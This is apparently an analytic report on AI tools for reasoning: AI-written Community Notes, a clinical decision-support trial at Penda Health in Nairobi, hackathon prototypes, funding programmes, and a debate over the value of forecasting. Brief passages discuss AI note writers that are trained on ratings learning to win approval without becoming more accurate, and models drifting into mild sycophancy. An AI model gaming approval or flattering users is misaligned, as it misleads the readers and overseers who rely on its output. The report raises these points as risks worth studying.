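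Li and Bakker therefore recalculated the scores using only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post. The AI notes then scored slightly higher, 0.21 compared with 0.18. They would also have been accepted a little more often, but that difference could be due to chance. Li and Bakker built the system they tested and have written papers with the Community Notes team, but the ratings came from more than 42,000 volunteers whom they didn't choose.

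The AI notes' advantage varied with the rater's politics. On a scale from 0 ("not helpful") to 100 ("helpful"), neutral and left-leaning raters rated AI notes about 10 points higher than human notes, while right-leaning raters rated them only about 1 point higher. The advantage was largest on subjects with established authorities, such as health, and small or absent on posts about AI-generated content. These raters could see which notes came from AI, so their opinions of AI may have affected their ratings.

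### Approval and accuracy

Both studies used ratings to measure the quality of notes, but ratings don't show how many notes contained factual mistakes. Li and Bakker found that raters marked 1.1% of the AI's notes and 4.1% of human notes as unhelpful, but a rater can reject a true note because it is irrelevant or accept a false one because it has a respectable-looking link. In the persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, people were poor at noticing false claims even over a whole conversation.

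This matters more for AI writers than for people because developers train them on the ratings. SpaceXAI trained one of the Community Writer's two models on what raters had found helpful, and other models to predict those ratings. Forethought's worry about epistemic misalignment applies here, since notes could become better at winning approval without becoming more accurate. The agreement rule gives some protection, because a note that flatters one side will put off the other. It gives less protection against a mistake that neither side has reason to question, such as a wrong date in a note about an earthquake.

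One system's notes also made up more than half of those accepted and received 55% of the views. If Grok consistently misreads a certain kind of chart, thousands of notes could repeat the error. An independent team could test for this by checking a random sample of accepted notes, including ones that volunteers on both sides liked, against the original sources.

The number of notes volunteers can rate could become the next limit. More than half of the notes without a verdict had fewer than ten ratings, and AI can write notes much faster than people can rate them. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) suggests using AI to predict readers' verdicts so that notes could appear sooner across the web. This would save volunteers time, but some notes would appear before people had approved them.

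### A safety net for clinicians in Nairobi

People judge AI's writing in Community Notes, while Penda Health, which runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, uses AI to check what people write. Penda's patients mostly see clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a year's supervised internship. These officers treat everything from babies' fevers to high blood pressure.

Penda's tool, AI Consult, originally gave advice only when a clinician clicked a button. Clinicians used it in about 60% of visits and often ignored advice that was correct. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe the redesigned version, which runs in the background:

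1. The clinician fills in part of the patient's electronic record, such as the diagnosis, and moves to another part.
2. The software sends the record so far to OpenAI's GPT-4o, along with local treatment guidelines and examples of serious and minor problems.
3. The answer arrives in about three seconds. A green tick means no concerns, and a yellow bell means there is advice the clinician can choose to read.
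4. If the problem could endanger the patient, a red warning pops up. The clinician has to acknowledge it before continuing, but can leave the decision unchanged.
5. If the clinician changes the record, the software checks it again.

Penda had first tried running the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to change. Clinicians also started to ignore red warnings when there were too many, so Penda stopped the tool from giving them for small gaps in a patient's history but kept them for missing vital signs such as temperature and pulse.

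### Fewer errors on paper

From January to April 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. Korom and colleagues compared nearly 40,000 visits. A panel of 108 doctors, who didn't know which clinicians had the tool, checked the records of 5,666 visits for clinically important errors. The table covers the main part of the study, from March. Its error rates are calculated from the reductions and the number of visits with the tool needed to prevent one error.

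| Part of the visit | Reduction in errors | Visits per error prevented | Approximate error rate without AI | Approximate error rate with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 32% | 11.3 | 28% | 19% |
| Tests | 10% | 27.8 | 35% | 31% |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 18.1 | 35% | 29% |
| Treatment | 13% | 13.9 | 57% | 49% |

AI Consult prevented many errors, but the panel still found a treatment error in about half of the visits where clinicians had the tool. Some of the improvement may also have been in record-keeping. Clinicians with AI Consult wrote longer notes, and a doctor who sees only the notes can't tell whether the clinician never asked a question or just didn't write down the answer. When two doctors on the panel read the same record, they agreed on whether it contained an error only modestly more often than chance.

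OpenAI paid for the study, helped analyse it and chose the panel. Staff from OpenAI and Penda were among the authors, so both organisations had an interest in a good result.

In the first month, red warnings went unresolved about as often among clinicians who could see AI Consult's warnings as among colleagues who couldn't. Penda then made the tool faster, had respected clinicians coach their colleagues, and showed clinicians how they ranked at resolving red warnings. The share of visits with an unresolved red warning fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool, compared with 40% in the other group. The estimated reduction in treatment errors rose from 4% in the first month, which could have been chance, to 13% afterwards.

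This supports premise 4, that deliberate effort can change which tools people use, though Penda's effort went into getting people to use a tool they already had. Because Penda made several changes at about the same time, nobody can tell how much each one helped. A clinic that bought the same software without the coaching might gain much less.

### No clear gain for patients

Eight days after their visits, 3.8% of patients whose clinicians had AI Consult said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the other patients. This difference could be due to chance, and about 60% of patients had no follow-up answers.

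A second study, designed to measure patients' recovery, began four days after the first ended. In Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues' *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, 103 clinical officers at all 16 clinics worked with or without AI Consult, again chosen at random. In the main analysis of 9,347 patients, treatment failed within two weeks for 2.2% of those seen with AI Consult and 2.0% of those seen without it.

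In the raw figures, the group without AI did slightly better, but the mix of clinics differed between the groups. One clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the AI group and 9% of the others. After adjusting for clinic and clinician, Agweyu and colleagues estimated that the odds of treatment failure were 23% lower with AI. The confidence interval runs from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the true effect could be zero. In absolute terms, they estimated an effect between 13 fewer failures and 1 more per 1,000 patients.

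Experts reviewed 2,000 records and again found better diagnoses and treatment plans in the AI group. Better decisions may have had little visible effect because 98% of patients did well anyway, and many minor infections clear up even after a poor prescription. The benefits of spotting high blood pressure or avoiding an unnecessary antibiotic might take years to show, but the trial found no significant improvement on either measure. Some clinicians in the group without AI may have used it in the earlier study and kept what they learned, which would make the groups more alike.

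Clinicians again ignored much of the advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 red warnings and judged 92% of them safe and appropriate, or mostly so, and about 4% at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20% of these cases and not at all in 23%. The experts thought the clinician's choice was justified in only 28% of cases. This matches the under-reliance in the kidney trial. It also suggests that finding a better way to get people to act on the model's advice would help more than improving the model.

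### Would a clinic without AI lose its patients?

Penda's clinics compete with other clinics and pharmacies, so they provide rare evidence on premise 2 from a real market. AI Consult cost only about four cents a patient, and clinicians who had it spent slightly less on antibiotics. But it didn't save time. In the first study, the median visit took 16.4 minutes with AI and 13.0 without it. In the second, visits took about 11 minutes either way.

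Patients didn't notice the difference in quality. Their satisfaction was the same in both groups of the second study. In the first study, Korom and colleagues found that 7.9% of patients who received inappropriate medicines sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate ones. They suspect that patients who wanted medicine were happier when they got it, whether or not they needed it. A clinic that refused AI and prescribed too many antibiotics might therefore keep its patients.

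All 36 clinicians who answered a survey said AI Consult improved the care they gave, and 75% said the improvement was substantial. The 21 other clinicians with the tool who didn't answer may have liked it less. Michigan Public (2026) reports that one clinician, Njeri, credits the tool with catching a child's illness that she would have missed, and a specialist later confirmed the diagnosis. Such accounts show how a tool can help, but nobody can check what Njeri would have done without it. The records of ignored warnings are better evidence of how clinicians used the tool, because they don't depend on anyone's memory or opinion.

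### Learning from the tool or leaning on it

A tool that catches mistakes could teach people to avoid them or make people less careful. The first study found signs of learning. Among clinicians with AI Consult, the share of visits in which the first check produced a red warning fell from 45% to 35%, while the share in the other group stayed between 45% and 50%. The clinicians with the tool were apparently making fewer mistakes even before it gave them any feedback on the patient.

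But the same software that gave the warnings also measured the improvement, and some clinicians may have learned what to type to avoid a red warning. The tool was still running during those visits, so the figures don't show how the clinicians would have done without it. Penda could find out by hiding the warnings for a few weeks and asking doctors who don't know about the change to review the records.

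Clinicians also showed small signs of relying on the tool. An early version showed nothing when it found no problem, so clinicians waited in case a warning was coming, and Penda added the green tick so that they would carry on. The tick can also give false reassurance. Korom and colleagues describe three cases in which the tool failed to suggest a safer choice, including one in which a woman in early pregnancy received a medicine she shouldn't have had. They found no case in which its advice caused harm, but their review couldn't show whether clinicians would have checked more carefully without the tool.

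In the first study, an infant with low oxygen died after the tool had issued several red warnings. This happened during the first weeks, when warnings didn't always appear on screen, and nobody knows whether the clinician saw them. Such a fault becomes more dangerous if clinicians come to expect a warning whenever something is wrong, because they can't tell whether the tool found no problem or its warning failed to appear.

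Agweyu and colleagues also warn that relying on automated reasoning for a long time could erode clinicians' skills. They cite a 2025 observational study by Budzyń and colleagues on the risk that doctors become less skilled at colonoscopy (examining the bowel with a camera) after exposure to AI. Observational evidence on this is hard to interpret. If doctors found fewer growths by themselves after their hospital introduced AI, they might have lost skill, but they might also have had healthier patients or less time for each one. A stronger test would randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for several months, then compare how well both groups perform without it. Penda's two studies each lasted less than three months, which may be long enough for clinicians to get used to a tool but is probably too short for their own skills to fade.

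## Case reports: prototypes, a fellowship and a funding programme

Unlike X and Penda Health, most projects in AI for epistemics start without staff to improve their tools or people who use them every day. Manifund and Elicit held a hackathon in early 2025 that shows how much a few people can build in a day. It is a small test of premise 5, that developers can build such tools now. Judges looked at nine projects, and three winners shared $10,000.

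| Prototype | What it does | Evidence or doubts on the day |
|---|---|---|
| Question writer | Suggests forecasting questions about the news page someone is reading | An organiser wasn't sure the questions were any good |
| Comment merger | Highlights the passages of a forum post that commenters dispute | It worked, but the forum it was built for already had good tools |
| Grant screener | Scores funding proposals and explains how each might help | Doubts about both the scores and the reasoning |
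| Paper checker | Looks for serious errors in published research | The team ran it on 100 papers |
| Consensus finder | Adds simulated participants who propose and vote on statements | No live demonstration |
| Personal predictions | Reads two days of a user's typing and writes predictions about their projects | Hard to extend beyond its maker |
| Debate analyser | Finds the points on which two newspaper columnists' disagreements turn | No real working demonstration |
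| Argumentative prompt | Makes GPT-4.5 push back on what the user says | Its maker found it better than other chatbots to argue with |
| Decision table | Helps a user weigh options by several factors | Praise for the layout, but its maker doubted the model's suggestions |

Premise 5 holds if it only means that developers can quickly build something that runs. The doubts were mostly about whether the output was any good.

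### The paper checker

Panda Smith of Elicit was on the team that built the paper checker, which uses a language model to find errors serious enough to justify retracting a paper. The model has to reason from the paper's content, not from information about the paper, such as who wrote it. Austin Chen, one of the hackathon's organisers, liked that the team had tried the checker on 100 papers, because a tool built on a language model can easily look good on one or two chosen examples.

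Smith had expected the models to catch some bad papers but was surprised by how many they seemed to find. Running the tool on 100 papers shows how often it flags one, but someone who knows the field has to check how often the flags are right. A developer could also test the tool on a mix of papers retracted for known errors and similar papers that have stood up to scrutiny. The retractions would have to be more recent than the model's training data, or the model might remember them.

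Stuhlmüller told the entrants that it had become realistic to review all scientific papers, and the cost of running the model supports him. Suppose a developer wants to check 3 million papers, and the model reads 15,000 tokens of each (a token is a word or part of a word) and writes 1,000 in reply. If the model costs $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written, checking them all would cost $120,000.

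- Reading: 3 million × 15,000 = 45 billion tokens, which cost $90,000.
- Writing: 3 million × 1,000 = 3 billion tokens, which cost $30,000.

The total is $120,000, or four cents a paper. A better model could cost more. Forethought estimated in December 2025 that a high-quality model cost between one and ten cents per 1,000 tokens of output. At ten cents, the writing alone would cost $300,000, which a university or a charity could still afford.

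This figure leaves out the engineers' time, access to paywalled papers, any raw data the model would need to spot invented results and, most importantly, the work of checking the flagged errors. Suppose 2% of the papers contain a serious error, and the tool catches 80% of these but also flags 5% of the sound papers. It would flag 48,000 flawed papers and 147,000 sound ones, so only about a quarter of its flags would be right. If an expert paid $50 an hour spent an hour on each flag, checking them all would cost $9.75 million, about 80 times as much as running the model.

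More computing power could reduce that bill. Running the model ten more times on every flagged paper would cost about $78,000. If this removed two thirds of the false alarms without losing any real errors, it would save $4.9 million of experts' time. Rerunning the model wouldn't help with mistakes it makes every time, such as misunderstanding a statistical method.

A developer could also avoid this expense by publishing the flags unchecked. Authors and journals would then have to do the checking, and three quarters of the accused authors would have done nothing wrong.

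### The grant screener

The grant screener scored every project on Manifund and summarised how each might help the arrival of very powerful AI go well. Stuhlmüller said he needed such a tool. Chen thought the problem important enough that he might offer a bounty for solving it, but he wasn't convinced by the screener's scores or its reasoning. He had once tried to build something similar, with only okay results, and admitted this might have biased him.

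A funder can check the screener's recommendations by reading the projects it recommends. Good projects that it rejects are harder to notice because nobody reads them, but the funder could read a random sample of the rejections. Suppose the screener rejects 450 of 500 proposals, and the funder samples 45 of the rejected ones and finds two worth supporting. The screener has then probably missed about 20 good projects, though with such a small sample the true number could be much lower or higher. This check only tests whether the screener agrees with the funder, and it may take years to learn whether the funder was right.

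### How to tell whether a tool improves thinking

The hackathon did little to answer Stuhlmüller's question about what evidence would show that a tool improves people's thinking. Chen found the paper checker the most fun to play with and could imagine it going viral, but a checker that wrongly accused authors might be just as fun.

Researchers could run a better test on the argumentative prompt, for example. It resembles the "honest friend" in *Hackathon categories*, a system that looks for the worst weaknesses in a piece of writing and explains them kindly. They might insert a known mistake into a set of essays, then give half the people revising them the argumentative chatbot and the other half an ordinary one. They would record whether the chatbot pointed out the mistake and whether the person corrected it. They would also have to count the sound passages people spoiled because the chatbot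 objected to them, since otherwise a chatbot that objected to everything would get a perfect score.

Testers can also examine a tool's stated reasons. Coefficient Giving suggests asking a model to justify an answer, then changing the factor it cites to see whether the answer changes. If the grant screener gives a project a low score and cites the applicant's lack of experience, a tester can add ten years of experience to the application and run it again. If the score stays the same, inexperience was probably not the reason.

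These tests are cheap enough for a small team to run. They can show that a tool finds errors or helps people revise better, but not that a foundation using it for a year would make wiser grants.

### Forethought's design sketches

In December 2025, Forethought published sketches of five tools that it thought near-term AI could power. The tools are more ambitious than the hackathon's prototypes, and Forethought expects that getting most of them adopted will be harder than building them.

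"Community Notes for everything" is a version of the hackathon brief's idea of showing context beside misleading claims on any website. AI systems would predict which notes readers would find helpful, and readers' actual reactions would correct the predictions. Forethought roughly estimates that covering a tweet-length post would cost between one and ten cents, which is at most a thousandth of a cent per reader for a post with 10,000 readers.

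The cost matters more for a tool that works for one person. Another sketch is a layer that highlights misleading rhetoric as someone reads. Someone reading 30 pages an hour, at 20 sentences a page, reads 600 sentences. Five model calls per sentence, at 1,000 tokens each, use 3 million tokens an hour. Forethought puts the price at a dollar or more, and perhaps tens or hundreds of dollars. Few people would pay that to read the news, but an editor might pay it once for an article that many people will read.

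Reliability tracking would show how well a public figure's past statements have held up. The software would collect someone's statements and sort them into factual claims, predictions and promises. It would compare the claims with primary sources, the predictions with what happened, and the promises with what the person did. A reader might learn that a chief executive is accurate about sales but always late with products. Assessing one person could cost from a few cents to hundreds of dollars, depending on how many statements the software examines and how thoroughly.

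A simple accuracy score would be easy to game. A commentator who makes 100 predictions that everyone already agrees with might get 95 right. Another who makes 100 predictions that most experts consider unlikely, and gets 50 right, has a worse record despite telling people far more. Forethought suggests also measuring how interesting people's claims are and tracking who deletes old statements. For vague claims, it suggests averaging over the plausible interpretations. People with poor scores might sue or set up rival trackers, so it also suggests making the method open to inspection.

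Forethought hopes such tools would work mainly by changing what people choose to say. A politician who expects someone to notice a false claim has less reason to make it. But this depends on voters punishing the politician, and Sourbut's account of tribal cognition suggests that loyal supporters often won't.

Adoption poses a similar problem. The tools do the most good when they reach many people, but most people don't care enough to seek them out. X could show notes to all its users because it owns the platform, while an independent developer has to persuade people to install something. Forethought proposes building the tools into existing platforms, or giving them to experts whose work reaches everyone else. Hardly anyone looks at weather satellite data, for example, but many people get better forecasts because meteorologists use it.

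### Paying people for longer than a day

The Future of Life Foundation (FLF) used its 2025 fellowship, which it described as an incubator, to try to find people who could turn design sketches into working tools. The job posting, *AI for Human Reasoning Fellowship*, offered fellows between $25,000 and $50,000 for 12 weeks, from 14 July to 3 October. They could work in a shared office in the San Francisco Bay Area and get expert advice while they planned and built pilot projects. In its announcement, FLF said that AI for human reasoning "could be decisive in averting existential risk".

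In twelve weeks, a team can watch people use a prototype and rebuild the parts that fail, as Penda did when clinicians ignored its warnings. Twelve weeks is too short to show whether a tool improves decisions whose results take a year to appear. A project's survival after its funding ends is not a good measure of its value either, because a tool that flatters its users may find customers more easily than one that corrects them.

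### A funding programme that closed early

Coefficient Giving's request for proposals was a much larger attempt to build the field. The funder planned to spend $8–10 million, with typical grants of $100,000 to $1 million over six months to two years. It asked for work on AI for forecasting and AI for sound reasoning, and expected to fund more forecasting work because it had a clearer idea of what it wanted there.

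Coefficient Giving based the request on which problems it thought companies would fix anyway. It expected them to stop their models from inventing court cases, because customers notice such errors. It was more worried about subtle biases that don't hurt sales, and about mild sycophancy, which can increase sales. It also considered Todd's worry that such projects could speed up AI in general, but judged the net effect more likely to be good because the sums were modest and the tools would mostly help models express knowledge accurately.

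It wrote that leading models might match superforecasters before 2030, which proved cautious when the Forecasting Research Institute reported likely parity in July 2026. By then the programme had ended. Coefficient Giving stopped taking applications on 7 February 2026, as planned. On 25 February it announced that it was winding down its Forecasting Fund and would probably support fewer of the proposed projects than it had said. The fund became inactive on 30 March, though Coefficient Giving still makes what it calls key forecasting grants through other funds, such as the one for transformative AI. It gave no reason for the closure in either announcement.

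Without a known reason, the closure is poor evidence about the tools. The funder may have lost confidence in forecasting, or it may have decided that specialists in AI risk were better placed to choose the grants. It did not abandon the subject altogether. CSDE's *Coefficient Giving* (2026), a notice that a University of Washington research centre posted on 19 March, lists AI for epistemics and forecasting among the subjects of another of the funder's calls. But that call pays for courses, workshops and similar events, so it offers little support for building software.

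The episode does show a practical weakness in premise 4 (that deliberate effort can change which tools people build). If a tool has no commercial market, its developer depends on a few donors, and one donor's reorganisation can end the effort.

### Whether forecasting changes decisions

*Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It*, a post by a forecaster who was once top-ranked on the prediction platform Manifold, welcomed the closure. It argues that funders linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with the resources it has, have spent nearly $100 million on forecasting without demonstrably improving decisions. By comparison, charities can point to hens living outside cages and people who did not die of malaria.

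The author compares forecasting to cryptocurrency, another tool whose fans look for problems to solve with it. Much of the money went to platforms and software, whereas funders who valued forecasts would have bought forecasts. Forecasting is also fun, which makes it easy to mistake for useful work. Someone who moves a market's estimate from 57% to 53% may feel that the world is better informed, even though nobody will act differently.

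A forecast is useful for a decision only if it could change the decision. Suppose a grant costs $100,000 and would do $200,000 worth of good if the project succeeds. The funder should pay if the chance of success is above 50%. If the funder believes the chance is 60% and a better forecast puts it at 40%, the forecast prevents an expected loss of $20,000. If the better forecast is 80%, it changes nothing, because the funder was going to pay anyway. A grantmaker at the charity Founders Pledge made a similar point in reply to the post, saying they knew of no important institution that would respond differently to forecasts of 63% and 65%, and so saw little value in further work on precision.

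The chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute replied that its work had influenced AI companies' safety policies and advised senior US national security officials, but that most details were confidential. This is plausible, since some policy advice can't be made public, but outsiders can't check it and the institute has an interest in being believed. One public example is more modest. The institute's forecasts suggested that AI would soon master most existing tests, which partly inspired Coefficient Giving to fund better ones. The chief executive also conceded having hoped that forecasting research would have far more impact than it did.

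Someone from the Swift Centre, which sells forecasting to organisations, agreed that too much money had gone to platforms and research. The centre was advising a British minister's team, and this person thought funders had neglected that sort of work. The lack of it would explain why so few decisions had visibly improved.

Another reply gives a clearer example of a forecast changing a decision. An economics researcher uses forecasts of an experiment's results to decide how many participants to recruit. If colleagues expect an effect half as large as the researcher had assumed, the experiment needs about four times as many. Without the forecast, the researcher might run an experiment too small to detect the effect. The critic had suggested just asking three smart people, but the researcher pointed out that this is forecasting too. In the researcher's own data, averaging several people's forecasts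 cut the squared error by about 60%, and further adjustments cut the remainder by about 60% again, leaving about 16% of the original error.

Influence alone doesn't show that a decision improved. One commenter credited forecasts about lab-grown meat with redirecting millions of dollars to better uses, but another doubted that the forecasts had moved people in the right direction. On LessWrong, where *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It* also appeared, a reader argued that prediction markets had made news outlets more careful about elections, after some outlets gave Hillary Clinton a 99% chance of winning in 2016. But their embarrassment that year could have made them more careful even without the markets.

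The same economics researcher was planning a randomised trial of how forecasts affect decisions in the field. In such a trial, researchers could give forecasts to some officials but not others, then compare their choices. If both groups made the same choices, that would support the critic's case much more strongly than the lack of public success stories does. If the choices differed, the researchers would still have to find out which turned out better.

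### Whether AI forecasts will be easier to adopt

In his analysis for Forethought, Finnveden expected AI forecasts to spread more easily than human ones have, partly because AI would eventually be far better than human experts. AI forecasters haven't reached that level yet, and their main advantage so far is cost. The Forecasting Research Institute's chief executive also expects AI forecasters to let officials use confidential documents that they could never show to a crowd. That would do more for those who want forecasts but can't get them than for those who already have forecasts and ignore them.

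Coefficient Giving warned that accuracy alone is often not enough to convince decision-makers, and wanted AI systems that could explain their reasoning to people with different backgrounds.

Quick AI forecasts could also remove some of the benefit of human forecasting. When the Founders Pledge grantmaker investigated a grant to start a forecasting practice at a security think tank, almost everyone interviewed saw accurate forecasts as a side effect. They valued the work of producing them, in which colleagues had to agree on a precise question, find out where they disagreed and say what would change their minds. A ministry that gets its probabilities from an AI system in ten minutes can skip that work. To keep the benefit, it could ask its staff to write down their own forecasts and reasons before they see the system's answer.
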